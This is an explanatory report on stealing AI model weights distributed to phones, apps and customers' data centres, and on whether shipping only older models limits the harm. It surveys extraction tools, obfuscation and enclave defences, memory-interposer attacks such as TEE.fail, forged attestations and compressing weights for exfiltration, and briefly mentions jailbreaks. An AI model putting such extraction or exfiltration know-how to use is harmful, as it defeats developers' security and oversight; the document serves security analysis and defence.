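# Theft of locally distributed AI model weights, and whether distributing only older models limits the damage

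## What it means to distribute a model's weights, and why a lag might protect them

The companies behind the best-known commercial AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have mostly kept those models on their own or a cloud partner's servers and sold access over the internet. Increasingly, developers also install models on hardware that other people hold, such as a company's data centre, a government laboratory's supercomputer or a phone. A model is essentially a file, so whoever has the machine may find a way to copy it.

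One proposed protection is a lag, in which the developer distributes only older models and keeps the newest in-house, so that a thief never gets the best one. Whether this limits the damage depends on what the thief has taken and how quickly it loses its value.

### Weights, and why a copy is as good as the original

A language model converts a request into numbers, repeatedly multiplies and adds them using stored numbers called weights, and converts the result into the next piece of text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them on very large collections of text until the model predicts text well, after which they stay fixed. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

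Nearly all the expense of a model is in training, the process of finding the right numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, puts the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such weights independently takes the computing power, data and methods that went into them. According to RAND, a thief with a copy needs only the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

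A stolen copy of a model's weights is identical to the original and does everything it does. According to *CloakLM*, a 2026 proposal for hiding weights in a processor's memory, a competitor could use the copy, sell access to it, or fine-tune it (train it further for a new purpose) at negligible marginal cost. The paper also notes that a model in service stays unchanged across millions of requests. Stolen weights keep working whatever the developer does to its own copy, whereas a company can cancel a stolen password and issue a new one.

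The developer also cannot get the weights back. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in 2024 that when a developer publishes a model on purpose, a website can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. Leaked weights are also impossible to recover. RAND counts at least one leak, and perhaps two, of models that ranked among the strongest of their day, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

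A copied model runs without the filters and usage monitoring on the developer's servers. Refusals trained into the weights are copied with them, but users can get around these by fine-tuning the model or jailbreaking it (wording a request so that the model complies anyway), as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes of openly released models.

### How large the file is

The size of the file follows from how many weights, or parameters, the model has and how many bits of storage each one takes. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

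size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Apple (2025) described a model of about 3 billion parameters for its phones and computers, compressed to 2 bits per parameter. If every parameter takes exactly 2 bits, the model takes up 3 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 750 million bytes, or 0.75 gigabytes. This compression, called quantization, stores each number less precisely, which somewhat reduces the model's accuracy. *MITRA* (2026), an assistant that physicists built to search their collaboration's internal documents, uses an open model of 7.2 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The same calculation gives a file of 3.6 gigabytes, which fits easily on a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory.

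RAND's 2024 study assumes that frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes, and reasons that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each would fill 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about 44 hours to send it out of the building. Apple's 0.75 gigabytes of weights would take one minute. Size therefore gives the least protection to the models that developers distribute most widely.

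### Forms of distribution, from most control to least

A hosted model runs only on the premises of its developer or the developer's cloud partner. Customers send requests and receive answers over a network, but they never receive the weights. The developer can refuse requests, close an account, fix a fault quickly or withdraw the model. However, *CloakLM* describes how running a model for many users spreads its weights across rented processors, shared data centres and distant sites.

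A closed model becomes a distributed model when its weights sit on hardware in someone else's possession, as they do when a vendor manages machines inside a customer's building. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the customer supplies space and power while Amazon runs the equipment. Google also offers a version in which the customer owns the machine. According to Google Cloud, the customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia processors, in a configuration that Google has certified, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to keep data and weights hidden even from the machine's owner. The server must also stay in contact with Google over the internet to prove that nobody has altered the software. If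 contact fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection returns, so Google can still stop the model from running on hardware it doesn't possess.

That switch cannot work on a system with no outside connection, which some government customers require. Google sells a fully disconnected version on hardware it supplies (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). OpenAI has gone further and put a model on a US government machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3, then the company's latest reasoning model, for researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories. Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year. An OpenAI representative brought the weights there in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to an article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.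 At such a site, the developer has to rely on the operator's guards and rules, though those of a weapons laboratory are strict.

Software on phones and laptops has no such custodian. Anyone who buys the device has the file and can examine it in private for as long as they like. The models are smaller, but they are growing. Apple's 2026 generation includes an on-device model of 20 billion parameters, several times larger than a phone's working memory could comfortably hold. Every device that has the model therefore keeps the complete weights in flash storage and loads only the parts that a given request needs, between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time. Shipping models this way goes against ordinary security advice. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* tells organisations to store weights on secure servers and not on local devices.

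An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Developers give up the most control when they release a model this way, because they can't shut it off or see what people do with it. Open release also leaves nothing to steal, and RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once it is public.

### Why customers want a local copy

Privacy is the reason given most often for running models locally. Hospitals, government agencies and companies with trade secrets prefer to keep sensitive data on their own infrastructure, and *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) calls this critical for them. The physicists who built *MITRA* had the same concern about unpublished results. Software companies may face limits on sending their source code to an outside service, a use case mentioned in Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).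 Some countries also legally require certain kinds of data to stay within their borders or on the organisation's own premises.

Speed and cost are also reasons to run a model locally. Sambi quotes a statement from Samsung's IT services company that it uses Gemini locally to analyse factory sensor readings in real time, without the delay of a round trip to the cloud. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* finds that, for a workload of about 15 requests per second, the one-time hardware cost of $150,000 is less than a quarter of the yearly bill for a cloud service. A local copy can also work offline, which is useful on a phone without signal or on a classified network.

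Customers can already meet many of these needs with open-weight models. *MITRA* runs on one, and *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* attributes the industry's interest in local deployment partly to how fast such models are improving. By contrast, Sambi, a Google vice president, says that before Google's product, regulated organisations had to build their own systems slowly and at great expense. Either way, if a developer of closed models distributes nothing, these customers will use other systems, and if it distributes only old models, it must still offer something better than the open-weight models they can download for free.

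### Theft, distillation, misuse and open release

Theft of weights means copying the file itself without permission. The thief may be an outside hacker, an employee, or the customer who lawfully owns the machine.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, without copying its weights file, so that the new model acquires some of the other's abilities. Companies do this by agreement. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple's 2026 models are distilled from Google's Gemini models. A rival could also attempt it without permission, by sending a hosted model many questions and keeping the answers to train on. The result is a new set of weights, which the rival has to pay to train and which may be much less capable than the original.

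Misusing a hosted service does not involve copying the weights. NTIA notes that users can jailbreak closed models or weaken their safeguards by fine-tuning them through the developer's interface. But the developer still runs the model and can cut off such users when it notices them. Open release is a lawful decision by the developer, although the released files are as impossible to recall as stolen ones.

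Distributing only older models can protect the newest model's weights only against theft from machines outside the developer's premises. The developer usually still sells access to the newest model as a hosted service, where people can try to distil or misuse it. It also stores the weights on its own servers, where intruders can try to steal them.

### The case for a lag, in six premises

According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA's 2024 report recommended that the US government track the lag before the capabilities of leading closed models appear in open ones, as part of the evidence for deciding whether to restrict access to models. That lag is measured across the industry, whereas a developer that distributes only older models chooses its own. The argument that this protects anyone depends on six premises.

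1. **Some distributed weights will be stolen.** If the locks on phones and customers' servers held indefinitely, a developer could safely distribute its best model and would have no need of a lag. The policy is a second line of defence, for when the locks fail.

2. **The distributed model is well behind the frontier.** The distribution lag is the number of months by which the distributed model trails the frontier when it is distributed. Its length depends on what counts as the frontier, because developers also have stronger models that they have not released. Commercial pressure works against a long lag, since vendors like to advertise their newest models to customers who want them on site.

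3. **A thief gains little that is not already available.** The comparison here is with open-weight models, which trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Suppose that open-weight models trail the frontier by nine months and the distributed model by six. A thief who copies it on its first day then has a head start of three months before anyone can download an equivalent, and one who needs three months to break in has none. This assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities, which may hide a large advantage in one dangerous skill.

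4. **By the time of the theft, defenders have adapted.** A model that is good at finding flaws in software does less harm once the owners of that software have used a similar model to find and repair them. The adaptation time, how long defenders need to prepare for a capability once it has been shown to exist, may be weeks for some threats and years for others. The lag helps only where it is long enough to cover that time.

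5. **The stolen model stays behind.** Fixed weights do not improve by themselves, but a thief can train them further, connect them to better tools or spend more computing power on each answer. The premise fails if such work closes much of the gap to the newer model.

6. **It does not expose the newer model.** Developers seldom build a new model from nothing. Apple states that all the models of its 2026 generation, on phones and on servers alike, shared a common initial foundation before training specialised them. Methods may carry over between generations as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds that such know-how generally does not sit in any single file, as weights do, but is spread over source code, documents and people's heads. How much of it a thief can recover from an older model's weights is a separate matter.

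The premises are not equally important. If premise 3 holds completely, the thief's copy adds almost nothing to what the public can already download, and defenders have to cope with the capability whether or not anyone steals the model. Premise 4 matters most where premise 3 fails, either in the months before open models catch up or in particular skills where the stolen model is still ahead of all of them. Premises 5 and 6 concern the period after the theft, when an old model might become more valuable than it was when stolen. The sections below evaluate the premises in order, beginning with theft from phones and laptops, where the attacker owns the machine.

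## Theft from phones, laptops and apps

A thief can get a copy of the weights on a phone by buying the phone, whereas stealing them from a developer's data centre means getting past guards, passwords and people watching the network. Only one buyer has to succeed, because devices of the same kind generally hold the same file. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences in mobile AI, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider this attacker more realistic than one who has to tamper with what other people feed into their phones. Whether some distributed weights will be stolen this way, as premise 1 claims, depends mostly on how much work the copying takes.

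### Two ways to copy a model

The simpler way to steal a model is to read its file. Ordinary software reaches a device as machine instructions, which are laborious to turn back into readable code. A model arrives as a data file that lists its layers and weights, and a separate program, the inference engine, uses this file to run the model. Developers mostly choose among a few engines, nearly all with public source code. Each engine's file format has recognisable features, as Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), so an attacker can unpack an app and find the model without running the app.

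Encryption defeats that search by making the file unreadable without a key. However, the app has to decrypt the model before using it, which puts the readable weights in the device's memory. An owner with full control of the device can copy them from there as the app loads the model. Some apps download the model each time instead of storing it, but the owner can still copy the weights from memory.

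Researchers have also inferred parts of a model from a device's power consumption or memory timing. These methods mostly reveal the architecture, so a thief would still need the weights.

### Surveys of Android apps before 2025

The large surveys mostly describe apps from before phones ran general language models. The first, *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018), covered 16,500 Android apps and introduced a tool for finding and extracting the models inside them.

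For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun and colleagues scanned 46,753 apps and found that 41% of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. They then ran 82 apps that did use protection and searched their memory for the decrypted model. They triggered the machine-learning feature in 29 of these apps and copied the model from 18. The paper gives this as 66%, although 18 of 29 is 62%. The rate across all 82 apps is 22%, but the researchers never got the models in the other 53 to run, so the protection in those apps remained untested.

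Those 18 successes affected 347 apps that used the same models with the same protection, because many developers buy their models from the same suppliers. Of these apps, 186 relied on one supplier, the Chinese company SenseTime. A developer who distributes one model through many customers' products has the same problem, since an attacker can get the model used in all of them from the least protected product.

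*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the largest collection, from a 2024 study in which researchers extracted about 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Searching the app packages worked for 48.81% of all models, or 33.83% of distinct models. The researchers also tried more advanced attacks on memory and timing that others had published. These had worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps, partly because nobody could reproduce them. The evidence for easy theft is therefore much stronger for unprotected files than for protected ones.

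DeMistify, a tool also described in 2024, instead finds the part of an app's code that calls the model and writes a script that runs this part on demand, skipping obstacles such as licence checks. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%). However, a thief who uses a model through its own app does not necessarily have a separate copy to sell or fine-tune.

### SafetyCore and the models inside Apple's systems

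Researchers have recently turned from independent apps to software that Google and Apple install on phones. In November 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity in images. Google Messages uses it to blur such pictures and show a warning. The check runs on the phone so that private pictures never leave it, so the model has to be stored on the phone too.

Guyomard and colleagues, of the French company Skyld AI, found the model unencrypted in SafetyCore's downloaded files on a Pixel 6. Google had compressed the weights to 8-bit whole numbers, which prevent the calculations that attackers normally use to fool a model. The researchers converted the weights back to approximations of their original values and saw no significant difference in the model's behaviour. They could then calculate small changes to an image that would make the filter misjudge it.

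The main harm in this case comes from knowing how the filter works, because the same altered image should fool the filter on other people's phones. Another 2024 study, by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, gives an idea of how much the weights help. Attacks on phone models succeeded 89.03% of the time when the attackers had rebuilt the model, and 10.23% of the time when they could only send it inputs and see its outputs. Distributing only older models offers no protection against this harm, because an old filter still in use is as exposed as a new one.

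Apple's operating systems contain hundreds of small models for jobs such as sorting text messages, deciding when to finish charging the battery and recognising hand gestures. These models run on Apple's Core ML software. In November 2026, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues published *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, which they believe is the first systematic security analysis of them. They collected 1,137 model files and bundles, more than half of them from system images that anyone can download, so a thief may not need to buy the phone. The weights were readable as plain numbers in 368 of the files and bundles. The researchers also rebuilt 155 compiled models so that they ran in standard desktop software.

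The count of 368 includes copies of the same model from different platforms. For example, all 22 models of one file type on the iPad were identical to those on the iPhone. The count may also miss some readable weights, because the software sampled only a small part of each file. Agyemang and colleagues reported a crash and two leaks of internal information to Apple, which ruled that none crossed a security boundary. They did not ask Apple to rule on the readable weights.

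### What the defences cost and how well they held

Apple offers encryption to outside developers who put Core ML models in their apps. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, the security consultant Pastuszak (2026) describes how Apple's tools encrypt the model and send the key to Apple's server, and how the app fetches the key when it first runs. Pastuszak could not extract the key, because Apple heavily disguises the software that handles it, but could attach a debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs, to the app and send the model any input. Someone who does this can use the model on that device but has no file to publish or train further. The test does not show whether an attacker could have copied the decrypted weights from memory.

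Encryption also makes the app dependent on the key server. In a post on Apple's developer forum titled *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, a developer reported that models in production suddenly stopped loading, with an error that the server had no record of the key. *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips* describes an encrypted model that failed to load on an Intel-based Mac, although the unencrypted version worked there. These are single complaints and do not show how common such failures are.

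Obfuscation disguises the model's structure and weights without changing its answers. Other defences tie the model to one app, or run some or all of it in the phone's trusted execution environment, the hardware-isolated area described earlier. Huang and colleagues collected the following figures from the papers that proposed these defences, so most are the designers' own measurements of prototypes.

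| Defence | How it works | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Disguises layers and weights in the file | About 1% slower, about 20% more memory, app larger by 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes | Its designers later found it vulnerable to an attacker who watches the app run |
| DynaMO | Alters operations in pairs, so that the correct values appear only when both run | 28.1% more memory | Share of weights an attacker could extract fell from 98.76% to 52.52% |
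| MMGuard | Makes the model useless without a key tied to its app | Start-up 50 to 69% longer, or 449 milliseconds on average | Automatic protection worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| TZ-LLM | Runs a whole language model in the trusted execution environment | First output 5.2 to 28.3% later, the rest 1.3 to 4.9% slower | No successful attack listed |
| ArrowCloak | Disguises weights before they go to the graphics processor and corrects the results in the trusted execution environment | 46% more than the same set-up without the disguise | Designed to stop an attack that had broken simpler disguises |

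An obfuscated model still has to give the right answers, so the app must carry out a calculation equivalent to the original model's, and an attacker who owns the device can observe it. DynaMO's result is an improvement, but an attacker who can extract half of a model's weights has made considerable progress.

Developers can also compile a model into machine code, which removes the recognisable file. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested this protection on 96 compiled models and recovered nearly identical copies of all 88 whose weights were at full precision. The other eight had compressed weights, and their recovered versions averaged 72% accuracy on their first answer. The tool uses language models to work out what each piece of machine code does, whereas an earlier tool needed separate training for every version of the compiler. This protection relies on reverse engineering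 being tedious, so it will probably weaken as language models get better at reading code.

Trusted execution environments offer stronger protection but have little memory and often cannot use the phone's fastest processors. Many designers therefore keep only a small part of the model inside. NNSplitter, for instance, hides 0.002% of the weights, and without them the model's accuracy falls to 10%. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) explains how an attacker can undo this protection. A trained model's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and the values that NNSplitter has altered stand out as clusters. The attacker can then retrain only those weights and get a near-perfect copy.

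Disguising all the weights avoids this problem, but an attacker can sometimes reverse the disguise if the model was built from a public one. Many private models are, and further training changes their weights only moderately, so the attacker can compare the disguised weights with the public originals and use the resemblance to undo the disguise. Huang and colleagues describe such an attack on language models, called ArrowMatch, which ArrowCloak was built to resist. The attack needs a related public model, so it should not work if the developer trained the stolen model from scratch and has kept all related models secret.

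For general language models, TZ-LLM is the most relevant of these defences. It protects all the weights and adds only a modest delay. But it matters only if it is available on ordinary phones, and Huang and colleagues find that mobile platforms still lack widely adopted software for running models this way. The protection also can be no stronger than the hardware isolation it relies on, whose record the next section examines.

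When other defences have failed, watermarking helps to prove where a suspected copy came from. The developer alters some weights so that the model gives telltale answers to certain inputs. One tool, THEMIS, could mark the models in 327 of 403 apps, but it reduced accuracy by up to 12.76% when no labelled data was available. A thief may destroy the evidence by converting the model to another format or filtering its answers.

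### Whether anyone has copied the general language models

Most of the extracted models are small and do one job. The 687 weight files that Agyemang and colleagues inventoried total about 0.8 gigabytes, barely more than the 0.75 gigabytes calculated earlier for Apple's 2025 general language model alone. Huang and colleagues note that research on mobile AI security concentrates on computer vision, particularly image classification. A stolen spam filter may be useful to a competitor or a spammer, but it gives nobody broad new abilities. The general language models that Apple and Google distribute are the better test of premise 1.

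No one appears to have publicly reported extracting Apple's language model. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025), the model reaches Macs in a set of 23 disk images totaling 7.2 gigabytes. The computer checks a cryptographic seal on each image before using it. The seal shows whether anyone has altered the contents but doesn't stop people from reading them. The Eclectic Light Company could open one of the images and list its contents, which were security certificates rather than the language model.

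Developers could get the model more easily, because Apple let them download it. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for teaching the model new skills through small sets of additional weights called adapters. Any member of Apple's developer programme who accepted the terms could download the toolkit, along with a copy of the model that also ran on Linux machines. One developer's guide, *Training Custom Adapters*, gives the base model's size during training as 13 gigabytes. That is enough for about 3.25 billion parameters at 32 bits each, so the toolkit's copy seems to have been more precise than the 2-bit version on phones.

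This arrangement has since ended. In June 2026, a developer asked for a version of the toolkit to match the new operating systems and was told on Apple's forum, in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, that Apple no longer supported adapters. The reply gave no reason. The toolkit therefore provides no copy of Apple's 2026 models, including the one with 20 billion parameters.

The weights of Gemini Nano, Google's on-device language model, are circulating publicly. In 2024, while Google was testing the model in Chrome, users of Canary, an early test version of the browser, received the weights. One of them converted the file to a common format and published it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. According to the page, *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, the conversion took 7 hours and 20 minutes on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. The page lists 3.24 billion parameters, which closely matches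 the 3.25 billion Google gave for Nano-2 in *Gemini* (2023).

Other people built on these copies. *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0* offers a further conversion, meant to help other software run the model, and notes that nobody knows what licence applies. *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, the page for a separate copy by wave-on-discord, lists two models fine-tuned from that copy. But demand seems to have been low. The page for the first conversion showed 15 downloads in a month, although the site did not track downloads for every copy.

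Google later distributed the model much more widely. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reported that by May 2026 Chrome was downloading the weights to desktop computers by default. After users complained about the unrequested file of about 4 gigabytes, Google added an option to delete it. Google also updates the model regularly, according to its *Model management in Chrome*. Each update gives thieves another chance to copy the current version, and the first converter has already published a second version.

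Premise 1 therefore holds for Gemini Nano, whose weights ordinary users copied with ordinary computers. The file came from a test version of the browser, so a thief did not have to wait for the general release. A developer that ships a model as openly as Google did should assume that someone will copy it on the first day. The thief then loses none of the head start to the time spent breaking in, so any protection has to come from how far the distributed model trails the models people can already download.

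## Theft from customers' data centres

The large models that developers now install in customers' buildings are better guarded than those on phones. The vendor often runs the machines, and someone may notice when a server goes offline. But the customer, and anyone it lets into the room, still has physical access to the hardware. Whether premise 1 holds for these models depends on how well the machines resist a thief with that access.

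### Claude and OpenAI models in customers' buildings

In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres, which Amazon says had never been possible. The models run in AWS AI Factories, a product AWS introduced a year earlier. Business Quarter reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, and that the choice of models will vary by location.

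AWS installs the processors (its own Trainium chips or Nvidia's), the network and the storage in a room that the customer supplies with power and cooling. AWS authorises only its own personnel to run this infrastructure. The customer's staff send requests to the model through Bedrock, the same service they would use in Amazon's cloud.

AWS also installs AI Factories in space that a customer leases from a co-location provider, which rents out room for other organisations' servers. The people with physical access may therefore include the provider's staff, and AWS has less control over them than over its own employees. Several organisations, such as the agencies of a single government, can share one installation.

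Customers can choose among Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and those in a limited number of regions can also get Claude Fable (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). New models will reach the AI Factories at the same time as AWS's ordinary cloud regions (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude on-premises*). AWS therefore isn't limiting these customers to older models, although some of them can't get Fable.

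The arrangement is too new to have a security record, and few thieves can have had the chance to try to steal the weights. AWS needs three to six months to set up an AI Factory once the site is ready. Amazon describes its three named customers (a Turkish bank, a Brazilian legal technology firm and the energy company Petrobras) as "looking to" bring Claude on site. As of 3 December, KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) reported finding no price, no list of countries and no statement of whether the offer was generally available or still in preview.

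### What "zero operator access" covers

AWS bases its security claims on Nitro, a combination of dedicated hardware and a small hypervisor, the program that divides a server into separate virtual machines. Amazon says the newest version, Nitro v7, provides "Zero Operator Access" for both Trainium and Nvidia processors. AWS defines this as meaning that no person or system has any way to log in to the underlying server, read a virtual machine's memory or read data on encrypted storage. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none exposes customer data. On the product page for AI Factories, AWS goes further and promises that "no one, including AWS" can access a customer's sensitive workloads.

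These promises are mainly about keeping the customer's data from AWS and Anthropic, whereas the weights need protection from the customer. Much of the same design helps with that, because if nobody can log in to a server, the customer's staff can't either. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how customers can lock out their own employees, and a model's developer could presumably use the same technique. But blocking logins doesn't stop someone from opening the case and attaching equipment to the circuit board.

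The public evidence for Nitro's security mostly concerns other versions. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi, an AWS vice president, says that NCC Group, a security consultancy, has independently validated AWS's approach. Saidi also describes a mathematical proof that part of the hypervisor keeps virtual machines from reading each other's data. The proof is stronger evidence than testing because it covers every possible sequence of the operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. However, it applies to servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, not to the chips that run the model. It also assumes that the hardware works correctly, which is not true if a thief tampers with the memory.

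Cornelißen looked for an independent test of zero operator access in the new offer and found none. Amazon says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, and the Ukrainian report *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) adds that Amazon credits Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. Neither company has published the requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover a customer who attacks the machines or only the more usual threats of hackers and dishonest AWS employees.

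For government customers, AWS is willing to enforce rules on the nationality or security clearance of on-site staff. A government may want these rules to keep foreigners away from its data, but they also give a government that wants the weights some influence over who looks after them.

### How a trusted execution environment protects weights

As on a phone, encryption on disk protects the weights only until the model runs. Methods for calculating directly with encrypted numbers exist, but they are still too slow for large models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. The usual solution is to decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic describe a design for this that developers could use in a cloud or on a customer's premises. It works as follows:

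1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the site. The decryption key stays on a separate key server.
2. At the site, the processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory. The operating system can't read this memory, and the hardware disables the debugging tools that would normally let someone watch a program run.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret key of its own. This signed document is called an attestation. It includes a new public key, and the matching private key never leaves the protected area.
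4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the developer approved. If both are correct, it encrypts the decryption key with the new public key and sends it back, so that only the protected area can read it.
5. The software in the protected area decrypts the weights and loads the model.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's recent chips do this. The server encrypts the connections between the main processor and the graphics processors, and among the graphics processors themselves. A graphics processor releases its keys for these connections only after the attestation checks succeed. Without encryption, an attacker could steal a model by listening in on the connections. Researchers had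 already reconstructed models this way, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes.

Some accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, have no such feature. Engineers can connect one to the main processor's protected area, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight".

Even with Nvidia's encryption, the graphics processor's security depends on the main processor, usually made by Intel or AMD. The protected virtual machine on the main processor handles the sensitive code and data first and can configure the graphics processor. If an attacker breaks the Intel or AMD protection, Nvidia's is also at risk.

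A thief might also attack the key server instead of the customer's site. If the developer uses an ordinary cloud key service, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can give themselves permission to decrypt the weights. The developer can run its own key server instead, or keep the server offline except when a model has to load. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old software when someone finds a flaw in it. Otherwise an attacker can load the flawed version, obtain the key with a genuine attestation, and exploit the flaw.

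### Attacks through the memory slots

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules, which are small boards that plug into slots near the processor. Anyone who can open the server can insert a device called an interposer between a module and its slot, and observe or alter the data passing between them. In the autumn of 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that used interposers.

The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, SecurityWeek reports. WireTap broke the server version of SGX, one of Intel's earlier protection systems. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. Processors check for such duplicates at startup. Battering RAM's interposer is cheap and gets past that check, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*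 (2026).

The third attack, *TEE.fail*, works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix discovered it and used it against the newest protections from both Intel and AMD. According to The Hacker News (2025), they built the equipment from ordinary electronic parts for less than $1,000. Earlier researchers had estimated the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attacker must also take control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. After that, the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

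TEE.fail exploits a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory. The same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, as SC Media explains. An eavesdropper can't read the value but can see when it repeats. The researchers could work out a secret key by watching these repetitions while the processor used the key in a known procedure, such as signing a document. AMD's latest chips have a feature that hides encrypted memory from other software on the machine, but not from a device that reads the signals directly from the memory slot.

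The keys the researchers extracted included some that sign attestations. They came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status, so requiring the latest security updates would not have protected a developer.

### From a forged attestation to the weights

Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a document stating that the approved software is running in a protected area, when they are actually running their own software outside it. The signature is valid and the fingerprint is correct, so the key server sends the decryption key. The thief can then decrypt the copy of the weights on the customer's disks.

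The researchers showed that the central step works on Nvidia's system by running AI workloads without any protection while still passing its attestation checks. They did not steal a commercial model. To do that, a thief would also need the encrypted file, which is already on the customer's premises, and a key server that accepted the forged attestation.

A thief might not have to open the customer's server. Any machine of the same type could yield a valid attestation key, and a thief who buys one can attack it at home, where they can easily take control of the kernel. Developers can prevent this by releasing decryption keys only to specific machines they have approved. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the related problem of verifying that a protected virtual machine is running in a particular data centre. Such checks help against outsiders but are less useful against a dishonest customer,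 who already has an approved machine in the approved place.

Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither plans to fix it. They regard attacks by people with physical access to the memory as outside what these features are meant to stop. *PAL*M* (2026), a system that uses Intel and Nvidia chips to prove facts about AI models, also explicitly excludes attacks that place devices on the memory connections or swap the graphics processors from those it tries to resist.

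This is a reasonable position for a large cloud company, whose guards and cameras keep strangers away from the servers. It is much less reassuring when the servers are in a customer's building, because the developer must then rely on the hardware to withstand attacks by the people who control the building.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes one on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The researchers first exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its internal software, which let them run their own code on its built-in security processor. They then got past weak access controls and read a permanent secret, the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With the seed, an attacker can make a compromised machine appear fully updated. A developer can refuse to use Milan chips, but the case shows that a thief who waits may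 eventually find an easier attack.

None of these attacks targeted Nitro v7. AWS's isolation relies on its own hardware and hypervisor, so a method that works on Intel's or AMD's features may fail there. But nobody has publicly shown that Nitro v7 would resist an interposer. Inserting a device into a memory slot normally means switching the server off, and because AWS runs the machines, it would probably notice the outage. An attacker could instead try to tamper with the equipment before it arrives, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as a threat.

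### How Google's and OpenAI's arrangements compare

Customers own the server that runs Google's connected version of Gemini, so they have better opportunities to tamper with it than AWS's customers have. For example, an owner could fit an interposer before the model is installed, when an outage would not seem unusual.

Google's automatic shutdown stops the model when the server loses contact, which is useful if the server disappears or the customer breaks the contract. But it works only on the installed software, so someone who has extracted the weights can run them on another machine that never contacts Google. AWS's AI Factories also stay connected to a cloud region for management, and Cornelißen notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes a way to run them fully offline. The connection could help AWS notice trouble, but it can't undo a theft.

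OpenAI has no such connection at Los Alamos, but the laboratory's guards and locks are designed to stop foreign intelligence services, which is stronger protection than a bank or law firm can offer. They don't restrain the laboratory itself, so if the US government decided to study or copy the weights, OpenAI would have to rely on its agreement with the government.

### Getting the weights out of the building

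RAND argued that the size of frontier models makes them harder to steal unnoticed, and a developer can make theft harder still by limiting how much data leaves its network each day. Compression weakens this defence. Research from January 2026 found that a thief could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller before sending them out, with some loss of quality. If a network limit meant that the full file took 200 days to send, the compressed file would take between two and 12.5 days.

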